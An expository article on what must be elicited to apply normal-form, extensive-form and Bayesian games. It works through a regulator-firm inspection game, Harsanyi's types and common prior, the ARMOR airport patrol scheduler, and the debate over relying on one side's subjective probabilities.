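# What must be elicited to apply normal-form, extensive-form and Bayesian games: utilities, information sets, chance probabilities and type priors

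## The three classes of game and the inputs each requires

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each party's result depends on the others' actions as well as its own. A game is a model that describes who the parties are, what each can do, what each knows and what each wants, precisely enough to calculate what follows.

Before any calculation, somebody has to describe the game, which for a real case means finding out how the parties rank the possible results, who can observe what, and how likely various events are. Much of this information is in people's heads. Elicitation uses structured questions to put a person's preferences, probabilities or knowledge into a form a model can use. How much elicitation an application needs depends first on the class of game. A normal-form game is a table of strategies and payoffs. An extensive-form game is a tree of moves that also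 records who knows what at each point. A Bayesian game has players who are unsure what the others want or believe.

### Players, outcomes and utilities

A player is a party with a choice to make. A strategy is a complete plan for making it, and an outcome is what happens once every player has a strategy. Bonanno (2015), in an open-access textbook, calls these three things together a "game-frame", which becomes a game only when the players' preferences over outcomes are added. His example is a British television show in which two contestants each secretly choose "split" or "steal". If both split, each gets $50,000. If only one steals, that contestant gets $100,000 and the other nothing, and if both steal, neither gets anything. Stealing never brings in less money than splitting, but a contestant who likes the even division best, and who would rather see the money go to the other person than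 to nobody, should split whatever the other does. An analyst therefore can't tell what a rational contestant would do without knowing the contestant's preferences, and Bonanno complains that even game theorists sometimes assume selfishness without checking.

A player's utilities assign a number to each outcome so that the player prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility, which is the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. Shoham and Leyton-Brown (2009) give the classic proof, due to von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, that such numbers exist for anyone whose preferences over gambles meet a short list of consistency conditions. An analyst can multiply all of one player's utilities by a positive constant, or add a constant to them, without changing the preferences they describe, so the analyst cannot tell from two players' utilities which of them cares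 more. Utility is also different from money. Most people would take a certain $999,999 over an even chance of two million dollars or nothing, although the gamble has the higher expected sum.

A ranking of the outcomes is enough for some questions, and the first part of Bonanno's textbook covers games that need only a ranking. When players randomize or chance plays a part, players are comparing gambles, so the sizes of the differences between their utilities also matter.

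A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest expected utility against particular strategies of the others. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the rest, so no player can gain by changing only its own. The strategies may be mixed, meaning that a player picks among its options with stated probabilities. John Nash proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if players may use mixed strategies.

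### The normal form

A normal-form game is a tuple (N, A, u). N is the set of n players. A = A₁ × … × Aₙ is the set of all combinations of strategies, where Aᵢ is the set of strategies available to player i. For every combination in A, u = (u₁, …, uₙ) gives each player's payoff, which is the utility of the outcome to that player.

Nearly all the elicitation goes into the utilities, u. If each of the n players has m strategies, there are mⁿ combinations of strategies. Each combination needs a payoff for every player, so the game requires n × mⁿ numbers. Two players with two strategies each require 8, three players with four strategies each require 192, and ten players with only two strategies each require 10,240. Because the zero and unit of each player's utility scale are arbitrary, the analyst can set the worst outcome at 0 and the best at 1. This leaves two fewer numbers to elicit per player,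 a small reduction in a large game.

A small inspection game illustrates the role of the payoffs. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) defines an inspection game as one in which an inspector with limited resources checks whether an inspectee is meeting a legal obligation that the inspectee has an incentive to break. These games date back to the analysis of arms control in the 1960s, and *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys later uses in auditing, insurance and environmental surveillance. Suppose a regulator decides whether to inspect a firm, and the firm, without knowing the regulator's choice, decides whether to comply with a rule or violate it. Each cell below gives the regulator's payoff and then the firm's.

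| | Firm complies | Firm violates |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator inspects | −1, 0 | −6, −8 |
| Regulator does not inspect | 0, 0 | −10, 4 |

The regulator loses 1 by making a visit and 10 from an undetected violation. Detecting the violation halves that loss to 5, so the regulator loses 6 in total, including the visit. The firm gains 4 from an undetected violation and loses 8 from a detected one.

No pair of definite choices is stable here. If the regulator is sure to inspect, the firm complies. If the firm is sure to comply, the regulator doesn't inspect, so the firm violates and the regulator starts inspecting again. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) describes the same cycle for inspection games in general and concludes that both sides use mixed strategies in the only equilibrium.

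To find it, let y be the probability that the regulator inspects. A firm that violates expects −8y + 4(1 − y), or 4 − 12y, and a firm that complies gets 0. The firm will mix only if these payoffs are equal, since otherwise it would always choose the higher one. Setting 4 − 12y = 0 gives y = 1/3. Now let x be the probability that the firm violates. The regulator expects −(1 − x) − 6x, or −1 − 5x, from inspecting and −10x from not inspecting. These are equal when x = 1/5. At these probabilities, the regulator's expected payoff is −2 and the firm's is 0.

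The inspection rate of 1/3 depends only on the firm's payoffs, while the regulator's four payoffs determine the firm's violation rate. This is awkward for anyone advising the regulator, because the regulator can report its own payoffs with some confidence but the advice depends on the firm's. Suppose the firm's payoff from a detected violation is −4 instead of −8. A firm that violates then expects 4 − 8y, and the inspection rate has to rise to 1/2. If the regulator kept inspecting a third of the time, the firm would gain an average of 4/3 from each violation and would violate every time.

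The violation rate in the new equilibrium is still 1/5. Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025) derive the general rule in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*. If g is the gain from a crime, p the penalty, k the cost of inspecting and r the reward for a catch, the inspection rate is g/p and the crime rate is k/r. (In the example, g is 4, k is 1 and r is 5, while p is 12 because the penalty has to cancel the gain of 4 and leave the firm at −8.) A heavier penalty therefore reduces inspections but not crime, a result that has troubled students of law enforcement. When Ishikawa and Fontanari simulated finite populations whose members copy more successful peers, however, high penalties tended to drive crime out. The link between the firm's utilities and the regulator's best inspection rate therefore depends on both sides being in equilibrium, and could fail under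 a different account of how people behave.

The example also shows when a ranking of outcomes is not enough. A firm that loses 8 on detection and a firm that loses 4 both rank an undetected violation first, compliance second and detection last. From that ranking and the regulator's, an analyst can prove that neither side should be predictable, but cannot determine whether the inspection rate should be 1/3 or 1/2.

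Shoham and Leyton-Brown list several ways to read the firm's probability of 1/5. The firm might randomise. Its behaviour might be definite, with the 1/5 describing the regulator's uncertainty about it. Or the regulator might face many firms, a fifth of which violate. The arithmetic is the same in each case, but an analyst would ask an expert different questions, because inspection records might show the fraction of firms that violate, while a degree of uncertainty about one firm is a judgement.

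### The extensive form

The table leaves out the order of moves. An extensive-form game, as defined in a course chapter from MIT OpenCourseWare, specifies who moves when, what each player knows when moving, which moves are available and where each one leads. Shoham and Leyton-Brown write it as (N, A, H, Z, χ, ρ, σ, u, I). N is the set of players, A the set of actions, H the set of points in the tree where a player chooses, and Z the set of end points. The function χ gives the actions available at each choice point, ρ gives the player who moves there, and σ gives the point that each action leads to. The payoffs u are assigned to the end points. I sorts each player's choice points into information sets, which are groups of points that the player cannot tell apart. All the points in an information set must offer the same actions, since otherwise the player could tell them apart by the actions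 available.

Many trees also have chance moves, where the next step is random with stated probabilities. By convention, a fictitious player called Nature makes these moves and has no payoffs.

With n players and z end points, the analyst needs n × z payoffs. A chance move with b branches adds b − 1 probabilities, since they sum to 1. The analyst also needs the order of play and the information sets, which are facts rather than quantities. The information sets record whether a player could tell apart any two of its choice points that offer the same actions. The tree can still require fewer payoffs than the equivalent table. If the firm can see whether an inspector is present before it acts, it has four strategies (always comply, always violate, comply only under inspection, violate only under inspection). The table then has eight cells and needs 16 payoffs, while the tree has four end points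 and needs 8. The gap widens quickly as information sets are added, because a player with ten information sets and two actions at each has 1,024 strategies.

Who can observe what may matter as much as any payoff. Keep the eight numbers of the inspection game and change only what each side sees before it chooses:

| What a side sees before choosing | What happens | Regulator's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
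| Neither sees the other's choice | Inspection 1/3 of the time, violation 1/5 of the time | −2 |
| The regulator sees what the firm has done | The firm complies, with no inspection | 0 |
| The firm sees whether an inspector is present | The regulator inspects and the firm complies | −1 |
| The firm sees a binding inspection rate | A rate just above 1/3, and the firm complies | about −1/3 |

The first row is the game already solved. In its tree, the firm moves first and the regulator second, and both of the regulator's choice points are in one information set. The second row splits that set in two, so the regulator inspects after a violation, because −6 is better than −10, and stays away otherwise. The firm can work this out, and it complies. In the third row the regulator moves first and the firm sees its move. The regulator accepts the loss from inspecting because the firm would violate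 otherwise. The last row is a case of what *Recursive Inspection Games* treats as inspector leadership, in which the inspector can commit to a mixed strategy and the inspectee responds to it. By credibly committing to inspect slightly more than a third of the time, the regulator prevents every violation and loses about a sixth as much as in the first row. The firm gets 0 in all four rows, so an observer could not tell from the firm's results which row applied.

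Adding a chance move also changes the answer. Suppose that an inspection finds a violation with probability 0.8, and that a missed violation gives the firm its 4 and the regulator −11, the full loss plus the cost of the visit. The tree now has five ends, and so requires ten payoffs and one probability. A firm that violates and is inspected expects 0.8 × (−8) + 0.2 × 4 = −5.6. The same indifference calculation gives an inspection rate of 5/12 and a violation rate of 1/4, both higher than before. Unlike the penalty, the detection probability affects both sides' expected payoffs, so it changes both rates.

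### Bayesian games

The regulator in the first row of that table has imperfect information because it does not know what the firm has done. It knows the game, including the firm's payoff of −8. A regulator who is unsure whether the firm's payoff from being detected is −8 or −4 has incomplete information. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, distinguished the two in a footnote. Incomplete information concerns the rules of the game, including the payoffs and the available strategies, while imperfect information concerns earlier moves by the players or by chance. Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2008), in *Uncertainty About Payoffs*, draw the same distinction by saying that under imperfect information the game is common knowledge but the players' moves are not. Something is common knowledge when everybody knows it, everybody knows that everybody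 knows it, and so on.

To model imperfect information, an elicitor asks about sensors, reporting lines and timing, which someone familiar with the procedure can often answer. Incomplete information requires asking how probable it is that the firm is one kind rather than another.

A Bayesian game represents this second kind of uncertainty by giving each player a set of possible types. A type is everything a player privately knows that bears on the game, including its payoffs and its beliefs about the others. Shoham and Leyton-Brown write the game as (N, A, Θ, p, u). N and A are the players and their actions, as before. Θ = Θ₁ × … × Θₙ is the set of type combinations, p gives the probability of each, and the payoffs u now depend on the types as well as the actions. Harsanyi's list of strategies, types, payoff functions and a single probability distribution is the same in substance. In his model,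 a chance move at the start draws the types from that distribution, which turns incomplete information into imperfect information about the draw.

A Bayesian game can represent uncertainty about what the other players are able to do, because Harsanyi showed how to turn it into uncertainty about payoffs. If the regulator does not know whether the firm can hide its waste at another site, the analyst gives every type of firm that option, but sets its payoff so low for types without the site that they never choose it and the equilibria stay the same.

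A game with n players, each with m actions and k types, needs n × mⁿ × kⁿ payoffs. Two players with two actions and two types each need 32, compared with 8 without types, and three players with three actions and three types each need 2,187. The type prior, which gives the probability of each combination of types before anyone learns their own, needs another kⁿ − 1 numbers. This count assumes a common prior, meaning that all players start from the same distribution and condition it on their own type. Without a common prior, each type of each player can have separate beliefs about the others, so the analyst needs n × k × (kⁿ⁻¹ − 1) probabilities. For three players with two types each, that is 18 instead of 7. Lecture notes from Brown University's *Bayesian Games* (2025) call the common prior a strong assumption because it means that players can disagree only where they have received different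 information.

A strategy in a Bayesian game assigns an action to every type a player could be, including those the player turns out not to be, because the other players have to consider all of them. In equilibrium, each type chooses a best response.

In the inspection game, suppose the firm is either sensitive, losing 8 on detection, or hardened, losing 4. The regulator has only one type. The game formally requires 16 payoffs and one probability, although the two sets of eight payoffs differ in a single entry. If the two types are equally likely, the regulator inspects half the time, the sensitive firm always complies and the hardened firm violates with probability 2/5. The overall chance of a violation is then 1/5, which keeps the regulator indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting. The same pattern holds as long as the probability of a hardened firm is above 1/5. Below that, there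 are too few violations to make inspection worthwhile even if every hardened firm violates. Some sensitive firms must then violate as well, which requires an inspection rate of 1/3. The type prior therefore affects the advice to the regulator only through whether the probability of a hardened firm is above or below 1/5. Moving that probability from 0.19 to 0.21 raises the inspection rate by half, but moving it from 0.3 to 0.9 does not change the rate.

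### How much to elicit

Theorists and analysts give three answers to the question of how much of this an application needs. On the most demanding view, the analyst must specify every player's utilities, the information sets, the chance probabilities and a common prior over types. On this view, the analyst cannot advise the regulator until somebody has established what detection costs the firm, or at least how likely each possible cost is, in terms the firm itself would recognise.

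Others hold that one party's judgements are enough. A regulator who thinks there is a 30 per cent chance of a violation expects a payoff of −2.5 from inspecting and −3 from not inspecting, so it inspects. This calculation requires the regulator's four payoffs and its probability of a violation. The firm's utilities matter only insofar as they help the regulator estimate that probability.

The least demanding approach is to elicit only what the conclusion requires. The same regulator does not need the exact probability of 30 per cent, because any probability above 1/5 leads to the same decision. Each side's ranking of the four outcomes is enough to determine whether a fixed and predictable inspection schedule could be an equilibrium.

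## The view that every player's utilities and a common prior must be specified

The most demanding view comes from three articles that Harsanyi published in 1967 and 1968 about games whose players do not know one another's payoffs. He thought the theory of such games had made little progress because it seemed to need an endless series of beliefs. For example, what a regulator should do depends on what it thinks a firm's payoffs are, which Harsanyi calls a first-order expectation. It also depends on a second-order expectation, which is what the regulator thinks the firm thinks the regulator's payoffs are. The third-order expectation is what the regulator thinks the firm thinks the regulator thinks the firm's payoffs are, and so on.

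These higher-order expectations can change the advice. Suppose the firm in the inspection game is either an opportunist, with the payoffs in the original table, or honest, in which case it always complies. A regulator who puts the chance of an opportunist at 10 per cent has no reason to inspect, whatever opportunists do, because the chance of a violation stays below 1/5. A regulator who puts it at 50 per cent has to work out what an opportunist would do. If the opportunist believes the regulator's figure is 10 per cent, it expects no inspection and violates. A regulator who knows this faces an even chance of a violation and should inspect every time, for an expected payoff of −3.5 instead of −5. But if the opportunist knows the figure is 50 per cent, the regulator inspects only a third of the time in equilibrium. The regulator puts the chance of an opportunist at 50 per cent in both cases,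 and only its third-order expectation differs.

Nobody could elicit the whole series of expectations. Harsanyi represents a first-order expectation as a probability distribution over the other player's possible payoffs, and a second-order expectation as a distribution over such distributions. In a game with n players, each player has n − 1 first-order expectations and (n − 1)² second-order ones, or 9 and 81 when there are ten players. According to the Nobel Prize's *Award ceremony speech*, game theorists had regarded the difficulty as insurmountable until Harsanyi's articles.

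### Types in place of the regress

Harsanyi put each player's private information into one "attribute vector". It contains any information about the payoffs that the player has and some other players lack, and anything about the player's own beliefs that the others do not know. Each possible value of the vector is a type. The common prior over these types determines each player's beliefs about the others, including beliefs about their beliefs.

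His example is a price war between two companies, neither of which knows the other's costs or financial resources. He imagines four chance events before the companies set their prices. Two determine the companies' costs and resources, one for each company, and the other two determine how much each company learns about its rival. Each company sees the results of its own two events and knows the joint distribution of all four.

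The regulator's opinion of the firm can be the result of a chance event too. Suppose the regulator sometimes receives a tip about the firm, and the joint probabilities are as follows:

| | Firm is an opportunist | Firm is honest |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator has a tip | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Regulator has no tip | 0.05 | 0.45 |

A regulator with a tip puts the probability of an opportunist at 0.25/0.50, or 1/2. Without one, it puts the probability at 0.05/0.50, or 1/10. An opportunist puts the probability that the regulator has a tip at 0.25/0.30, or 5/6, and an honest firm puts it at 0.25/0.70, or 5/14. A regulator with a tip therefore has the second-order belief that the firm's probability of a tip is equally likely to be 5/6 or 5/14. The analyst can calculate beliefs of any order from three numbers, since the four entries in the table sum to 1. Three are enough only if the regulator has just two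 possible states of mind. If it might also put the probability of an opportunist at 3/10, the table needs another row.

The analyst can then solve the game by ordinary methods. In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by “Bayesian” Players Part II*, Harsanyi shows that every Nash equilibrium of the new game is a Bayesian equilibrium of the original one, and vice versa.

### Turning other kinds of ignorance into ignorance of payoffs

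Players may also be unsure what physical result a combination of strategies would produce, or which strategies another player has. Harsanyi reduces all these kinds of uncertainty to uncertainty about payoffs. A payoff is the utility of a result, so a player who does not know the result, or how much somebody values it, does not know the payoff. A strategy that may be unavailable, such as the firm's possible second site for its waste, is included in the game and given a very low payoff in the cases where it is unavailable.

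The analyst has some choice in how to classify what a player does not know. Harsanyi imagines an army that does not know how many guns the enemy has. If the analyst defines the enemy's strategies as percentages of its guns to fire, the army is unsure how much damage each strategy would do. If the analyst defines them as numbers of guns to fire, the army is unsure which strategies the enemy can carry out. The two descriptions are equivalent in the theory, so an elicitor can use whichever makes the questions easier for the expert to answer.

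Types can also represent uncertainty about what another player knows. Only a firm that gets advance warning of visits can plan to violate just when no inspector is coming, so a regulator who suspects a leak is unsure whether the firm has that strategy. The analyst can include a warned type and an unwarned type, and give the unwarned type such a low payoff from the plan that it would never choose it. The type prior then captures the regulator's uncertainty about the firm's information set.

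Facts that no player knows do not require types, because each player can average over them. If a new sensor is equally likely to detect 70 or 90 per cent of violations and neither side knows which, both can use the average of 80 per cent.

Harsanyi notes that even when the outcomes are sums of money, the other players may not know how much risk a player would take to get more. A regulator who knows the exact fine for a violation may still not know the firm's utility for paying it.

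### An opportunist and an honest firm

The analyst sets the honest firm's payoff from violating in the inspection game at, say, −100, whether or not an inspector comes, so that this firm always complies. Let w be the probability that the firm is an opportunist, and assume both sides know w.

If an opportunist violates with probability v, the regulator faces a violation with probability wv. As in the original game, the regulator is indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting when that probability is 1/5.

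When w is above 1/5, an opportunist can keep the regulator indifferent by violating with probability v = 1/(5w). The opportunist has the original firm's payoffs, so it will randomise only if the regulator inspects with probability 1/3. No other equilibrium exists in this range, because fixed choices set off the same cycle as before.

When w is below 1/5, the chance of a violation stays below 1/5 even if every opportunist violates. The regulator therefore never inspects, and the opportunist always violates.

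| Probability of an opportunist (w) | Regulator inspects | Opportunist violates | Overall chance of a violation | Regulator's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Never | Always | 0.1 | −1 |
| 0.25 | 1/3 of the time | 4/5 of the time | 0.2 | −2 |
| 0.5 | 1/3 of the time | 2/5 of the time | 0.2 | −2 |
| 1 | 1/3 of the time | 1/5 of the time | 0.2 | −2 |

At exactly w = 1/5, the opportunist violates for certain and any inspection rate from 0 to 1/3 is an equilibrium.

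In the earlier game with a sensitive and a hardened firm, the inspection rate never fell below 1/3, because sensitive firms began to violate when hardened ones were scarce. Honest firms never violate, so in this game inspections can stop altogether. An adviser to the regulator therefore has to find out why the better-behaved firms comply. Firms that comply from fear of detection and firms that would comply anyway have the same record under regular inspection, but they have different utilities and require different policies once offenders are rare.

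The opportunist's violation rate, 1/(5w), depends on w, the regulator's probability that the firm is an opportunist, so the equilibrium describes what happens only if the firm knows w. The table of tips shows what changes when the firm is unsure. A regulator without a tip puts the probability of an opportunist at 1/10 and never inspects. A regulator with a tip puts it at 1/2 and is indifferent about inspecting when opportunists violate 2/5 of the time. The opportunist thinks there is a 5/6 chance of a tip, so it expects an inspection with probability 5y/6, where y is the inspection rate after a tip. The opportunist is indifferent about violating when this probability is 1/3, which gives y = 2/5. The rate after a tip must be higher than 1/3 because the opportunist sees a 1/6 chance that there was no tip and so will be no inspection.

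### Whose probabilities they are

Harsanyi constructs the game from the point of view of one player, whom he calls j. The payoff functions, the list of facts that everybody knows and the way each player forms beliefs are all as j sees them. If another player would describe the situation differently, Harsanyi says, the game is equivalent to the real one only for j. That is enough to predict what j will do or to advise j. An analyst working for the regulator could therefore get every input from the regulator, including the firm's utilities and its beliefs about the regulator.

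Harsanyi describes the type prior as the view of a "properly informed observer", who has all the information the players share and none of their private information. The prior is therefore still not the regulator's current opinion of the firm. The observer sees the players as drawn from populations of possible players. In the price war, these are populations of companies with different costs, resources and means of finding out about rivals. In the inspection game, the observer might have read the industry's published violation statistics but not the regulator's files or the firm's accounts.

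In the tip example, the observer puts the probability of an opportunist at 0.25 + 0.05, or 0.30, while the regulator puts it at either 1/2 or 1/10. If an elicitor asks a regulator with a tip how likely the firm is to be an opportunist and enters the answer as the prior, the prior will be 1/2 when it should be 0.30. The elicitor has to ask what the regulator would think without its private information, and how likely it was to receive that information.

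Harsanyi acknowledges that the story of a random draw is partly artificial, because a chance move that picks a player's type seems to imply that the player exists before learning its own costs and beliefs. He also presents Reinhard Selten's version, in which each type is a separate player and a lottery decides which of them take part. The game with tips then has four players: a regulator with a tip, a regulator without one, an opportunist and an honest firm. Each knows its own situation from the start. Battigalli (2023), in *General Bayesian Games and Equilibrium*, calls the random draw a metaphor and explains it as a way to avoid writing out hierarchies of beliefs.

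### The consistency condition

For a single distribution to stand in for everybody's beliefs, the beliefs must fit together. Let cᵢ be player i's type and c₋ᵢ the types of all the others. If Rᵢ(c₋ᵢ | cᵢ) is the belief that player i actually holds when its type is cᵢ, and R* is the joint distribution, Harsanyi requires that

Rᵢ(c₋ᵢ | cᵢ) = R*(c₋ᵢ | cᵢ)

for every player and every type.

Requiring a common prior restricts the players' beliefs even in a small game. Suppose an elicitor questions the regulator and both kinds of firm separately, and gets 1/2 and 1/10 from the regulator and 5/14 from the honest firm. With a common prior, those answers fix the opportunist's belief about the tip at 5/6. If the opportunist says 1/2 instead, no joint probability table can produce all four answers, so the game has no common prior.

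Harsanyi (1968), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by ‘Bayesian’ Players, Part III*, calls a game consistent if such a distribution exists, and proves that the distribution is essentially unique. He advises analysts to use a consistent model unless they have special reasons not to, although he also extends the theory to inconsistent games. Following this advice, an elicitor who finds that separately elicited beliefs conflict would first suspect a mistake in the answers or a piece of private information missing from the types.

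The reasonableness of the default has been disputed ever since, as *Joint Coherence in Games of Incomplete Information* notes. Harsanyi defended modelling every player in full by appealing to rationality. In *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* (1982), he replied to critics who preferred to work from one player's probabilities, objecting that they were discarding the information that the players are rational and expect each other to be rational.

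### A Bayesian game at Los Angeles airport

In August 2007, police at Los Angeles International Airport began using a program called ARMOR to schedule vehicle checkpoints on the roads into the airport. From November, they also used it to assign dog teams to the terminals. *Deployed ARMOR Protection*, by Pita, Jain and colleagues, describes the model ARMOR solves as a Bayesian Stackelberg game. In a Stackelberg game, one side commits first, as the regulator did with its binding inspection rate. Here the police commit to a probability for each combination of checkpoints, and an attacker who has watched the checkpoints long enough to know those probabilities picks a road or stays away.

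Jain, Tsai and colleagues (2010), in *Software Assistants for Randomized Patrol Planning for the LAX Airport Police*, describe a model that needs four payoffs for each road and type of attacker, covering the police's and the attacker's payoffs with and without a checkpoint on the road. The police based these payoffs on estimates of how likely a checkpoint was to catch an attacker (which depends on traffic), how much damage an attacker could do by that road, and how capable each type of attacker was. Experts also provided confidential formulae for calculating a particular day's payoffs from conditions such as passenger numbers, the cost of the infrastructure and the publicity value of an attack.

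Half of these payoffs belong to the attacker. Jain and colleagues relied on the experts' estimates from intelligence for these because they could not ask attackers, which would have been ideal. They also could not get the attacker's payoffs by reversing the sign of the police's, because an attacker who is caught may still gain from the publicity.

An example in their paper shows how much depends on these estimates. An attack on a covered target gives the police 5 and the attacker −10, while an attack on an uncovered target gives the police −20 and the attacker 30. If the police cover the target with probability c, the attacker's expected payoff from attacking is −10c + 30(1 − c), or 30 − 40c. If staying away is worth 0, c must be at least 3/4 to deter the attack. Like the inspection rate of 1/3, this threshold depends only on the opponent's payoffs.

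The types represent different groups of attackers. Pita and colleagues give the example of a well-financed, hard-core group, with a probability of 20 per cent, and an amateur, with a probability of 80 per cent. The hard-core group could do far more damage, so the police's losses from its attacks are larger. The police wanted four types for the dog patrols. When new intelligence arrives, they can change the type probabilities, add a type or raise the payoff for a target they think someone plans to attack.

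A full payoff table for the dog patrols would have been impossible to fill in by hand. The largest version had 784 possible assignments of dog teams and eight choices for the attacker, which with two payoffs per cell and four types comes to 50,176 numbers. Jain and colleagues instead assume that payoffs depend only on which target the attacker chooses and whether the police have covered it. Seven terminals and four types then need 112 payoffs, plus those for no attack. In a test of their related program for the US Federal Air Marshal Service, with 2,571 flights, four payoffs per flight would still have meant 10,284 entries. They reduced this to 114, however many flights there were, by asking about attributes of flights and calculating each flight's payoffs from those.

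ARMOR needs every type's utilities but not all of Harsanyi's apparatus. The attackers observe the police's strategy, so their beliefs about what the police believe no longer matter, which ends the regress. The type probabilities are just the police's own. They also change the decision at a different threshold. In the inspection game, committing to an inspection rate just above 1/3 gives the regulator an expected loss of about 1/3, whereas never inspecting gives it an expected loss of 10w. The regulator should therefore stop inspecting only if w is below 1/30, instead of 1/5.

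Pita and colleagues tested how much the type probabilities mattered at the airport. With two types of attacker, the chance of choosing any given pair of checkpoints hardly changed as they varied the probability of each type from 0.1 to 0.9, and it changed noticeably only near 0 and 1. This resembles the flat stretch above w = 1/5 in the inspection game, and it suggests that the police could be badly wrong about a 20–80 split without much effect on the schedule. However, the test used only one set of payoffs.

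The program also did better in simulations than a schedule that treats all targets alike. With the dog patrols' actual game models, three teams on ARMOR's schedule gave the police an average payoff of 1.11, compared with −1.47 for six teams assigned uniformly at random. But ARMOR computes the best schedule for whatever payoffs the police enter, so with the same number of teams no other schedule could score higher on those payoffs. The simulations therefore show how valuable the weighting is if the experts' estimates are right, but they are not evidence that the estimates are right.

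Evidence from the airport is harder to interpret. Jain and colleagues report that checkpoints detected 4 drug-related offences in the fifteen months before ARMOR and 30 in 2008, and that total violations also rose substantially, but they warn that the number of checkpoints varied over the period. They did not attempt a controlled trial because attackers, travellers and the economy would have had to stay the same for months, and because attackers would have reacted to the alternation between schedules. The police were pleased with the program and chose not to change the schedules it produced. They had previously alternated checkpoints from day to day, a pattern an observer could learn, so some of the benefit may have come from randomising alone rather than from the payoffs and types. Arrests for loaded pistols and drugs also do not show whether the police had correctly estimated what an attack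 was worth to a terrorist group.

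## The view that one decision maker's judgements are enough

The police at Los Angeles airport chose the probabilities of the attacker types themselves, and nobody checked whether an attacker would have agreed. Kadane and Larkey (1982), in *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, had argued for relying on one side's judgements much more widely. They took the subjective view of probability, on which a probability is a person's degree of belief about anything, including what an opponent will do. A player with such probabilities faces an ordinary decision under uncertainty. She needs her own utilities and probabilities for the others' actions, and picks the action with the highest expected utility.

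In the inspection game, the only such probability the regulator needs is x, the probability it assigns to a violation. As before, it should inspect when x is above 1/5.

Levi (1998), in *Prediction, Bayesian Deliberation and Correlated Equilibrium*, restates the argument that no principle of rationality settles how a player should arrive at probabilities for other people's choices. In his view, whether the others are rational, whether they think she is, and what they want are all empirical questions, and she should use whatever evidence she has about how they behave.

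Past behaviour may be enough to estimate how likely the opponent is to take each action. *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (Banks, Gallego and colleagues, 2020) describes a standard method that gives each action a starting weight, adds the number of times the opponent has taken it, and divides by the total for all actions. If a regulator starts with a weight of 1 on violation and 4 on compliance, x, the probability of violation, is 1/5. If its next ten inspections find three violations, x rises to (1 + 3)/(5 + 10), or about 27 per cent, and the regulator should inspect.

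Players who reason like this need not reach an equilibrium. Suppose the regulator thinks a violation is 30 per cent likely and the firm thinks an inspection is 20 per cent likely. The regulator then inspects and the firm violates. Each choice is the best one given that player's own probabilities, but the firm would have done better by complying. Kadane and Larkey accepted this consequence. They also thought that, on the subjective view, some standard distinctions, such as that between two players and many, become less important, while the difference between playing once and playing repeatedly matters more.

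Howard Raiffa, one of the founders of decision analysis, came to a similar position by studying negotiation. Tsay and Bazerman (2009), in *A Decision-Making Perspective to Negotiation*, describe his 1982 book on negotiation as an alternative to a game theory of "impeccably rational, supersmart people". In Raiffa's asymmetric approach, the analyst works out what one side should do, using a description of what the other side is likely to do. Raiffa (2002), in *Decision Analysis*, gives the example of a negotiator who must decide whether to keep talking or break off without knowing what the others might do. According to *Negotiation Analysis*, a review of the field that grew from this work, analysts generally do not assume that the other side is fully rational or that everybody knows every element of the game.

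The description can draw on psychology. Tsay and Bazerman report that negotiators tend to be overconfident about getting the result they want. A regulator who thought firms were similarly overconfident would expect them to underestimate their chance of being caught, and would raise x.

Raiffa had also seen that experts would state subjective probabilities. From the late 1950s, he and his colleagues collected them from design engineers and marketing specialists at companies such as DuPont and Ford. They learned to ask for the same judgement in two ways and to show the expert any inconsistency. When people complained that such answers were a poor foundation, the statistician Jimmy Savage replied that it was better to build on a weak foundation than on none.

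### Harsanyi's answer

Harsanyi objected that this approach ignores the players' rationality and their expectation of it in each other. This objection matters most when the record is misleading. Suppose the regulator has inspected at every opportunity for years and never found a violation. Judging by the record alone, it would put x close to zero and stop inspecting. Someone who knows that the firm gains 4 from an undetected violation and expects it to act rationally will predict violations once inspections stop. Harsanyi added that game theory can help players form reasonable expectations even when they do not expect complete rationality from each other.

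Under Kadane and Larkey's position, the regulator can still use the firm's incentives as evidence. The two sides disagree about whether to assume that the other players are rational or to judge this case by case. Kadane and Larkey returned to this in *The Confusion of Is and Ought in Game Theoretic Contexts*, where they argued that researchers often confuse statements about how people should decide with statements about how they do.

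*Management Science*, which had printed the exchange, published several notes on it in 1983. Roth and Schoumaker reconsidered the arguments in light of some empirical results. Rothkopf's *Modeling Semirational Competitive Behavior* drew on bidding theory and proposed models of competitors who respond partly to a rational analysis of the situation and partly to other things. A third note, *On Choosing Between Rev. Bayes and Prof. Von Neumann*, described the two approaches as closely related but argued that managers should pay attention to the differences.

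Even if the regulator accepted Harsanyi's premise of mutual rationality, that premise by itself would not restrict x in the inspection game. A rational firm violates if it expects no inspection. It can expect no inspection if it thinks the regulator expects compliance, and the regulator can expect compliance if it thinks the firm expects an inspection. These expectations follow the same cycle as before, so any x from 0 to 1 is compatible with both sides being rational and expecting each other to be.

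Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, began from the criticism that players should simply maximise utility against their own probabilities. He proved that doing so leads back to equilibrium if the players have a common prior and it is common knowledge that each maximises expected utility. Their choices then form a correlated equilibrium, in which it is as if a random device suggested an action to each player. The suggestions may be linked, and no player could gain by ignoring its own suggestion while the others followed theirs.

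In the inspection game, Aumann's conditions leave the regulator no freedom at all. Whenever it inspects, it must think a violation at least 1/5 likely, and whenever it stays away, at most 1/5. Whenever the firm violates, it must think an inspection at most 1/3 likely, and whenever it complies, at least 1/3. Only one set of joint probabilities meets all four conditions:

| | Firm complies | Firm violates |
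|---|---|---|
| Regulator inspects | 4/15 | 1/15 |
| Regulator does not inspect | 8/15 | 2/15 |

These are the probabilities of the original equilibrium, and they make x exactly 1/5 whatever the regulator does. A regulator who sincerely puts x at 30 per cent, in a game whose payoffs both sides know, must therefore reject either the common prior or the common knowledge of rationality. Kadane and Larkey would see no reason for the regulator to revise its 30 per cent to fit those assumptions. Frahm's *Cognizance vs. Ignorance in Aumann’s Model of Strategic Conflict* (2016) also disputes Aumann's claim that correlated equilibrium is an unavoidable consequence of Bayesian rationality.

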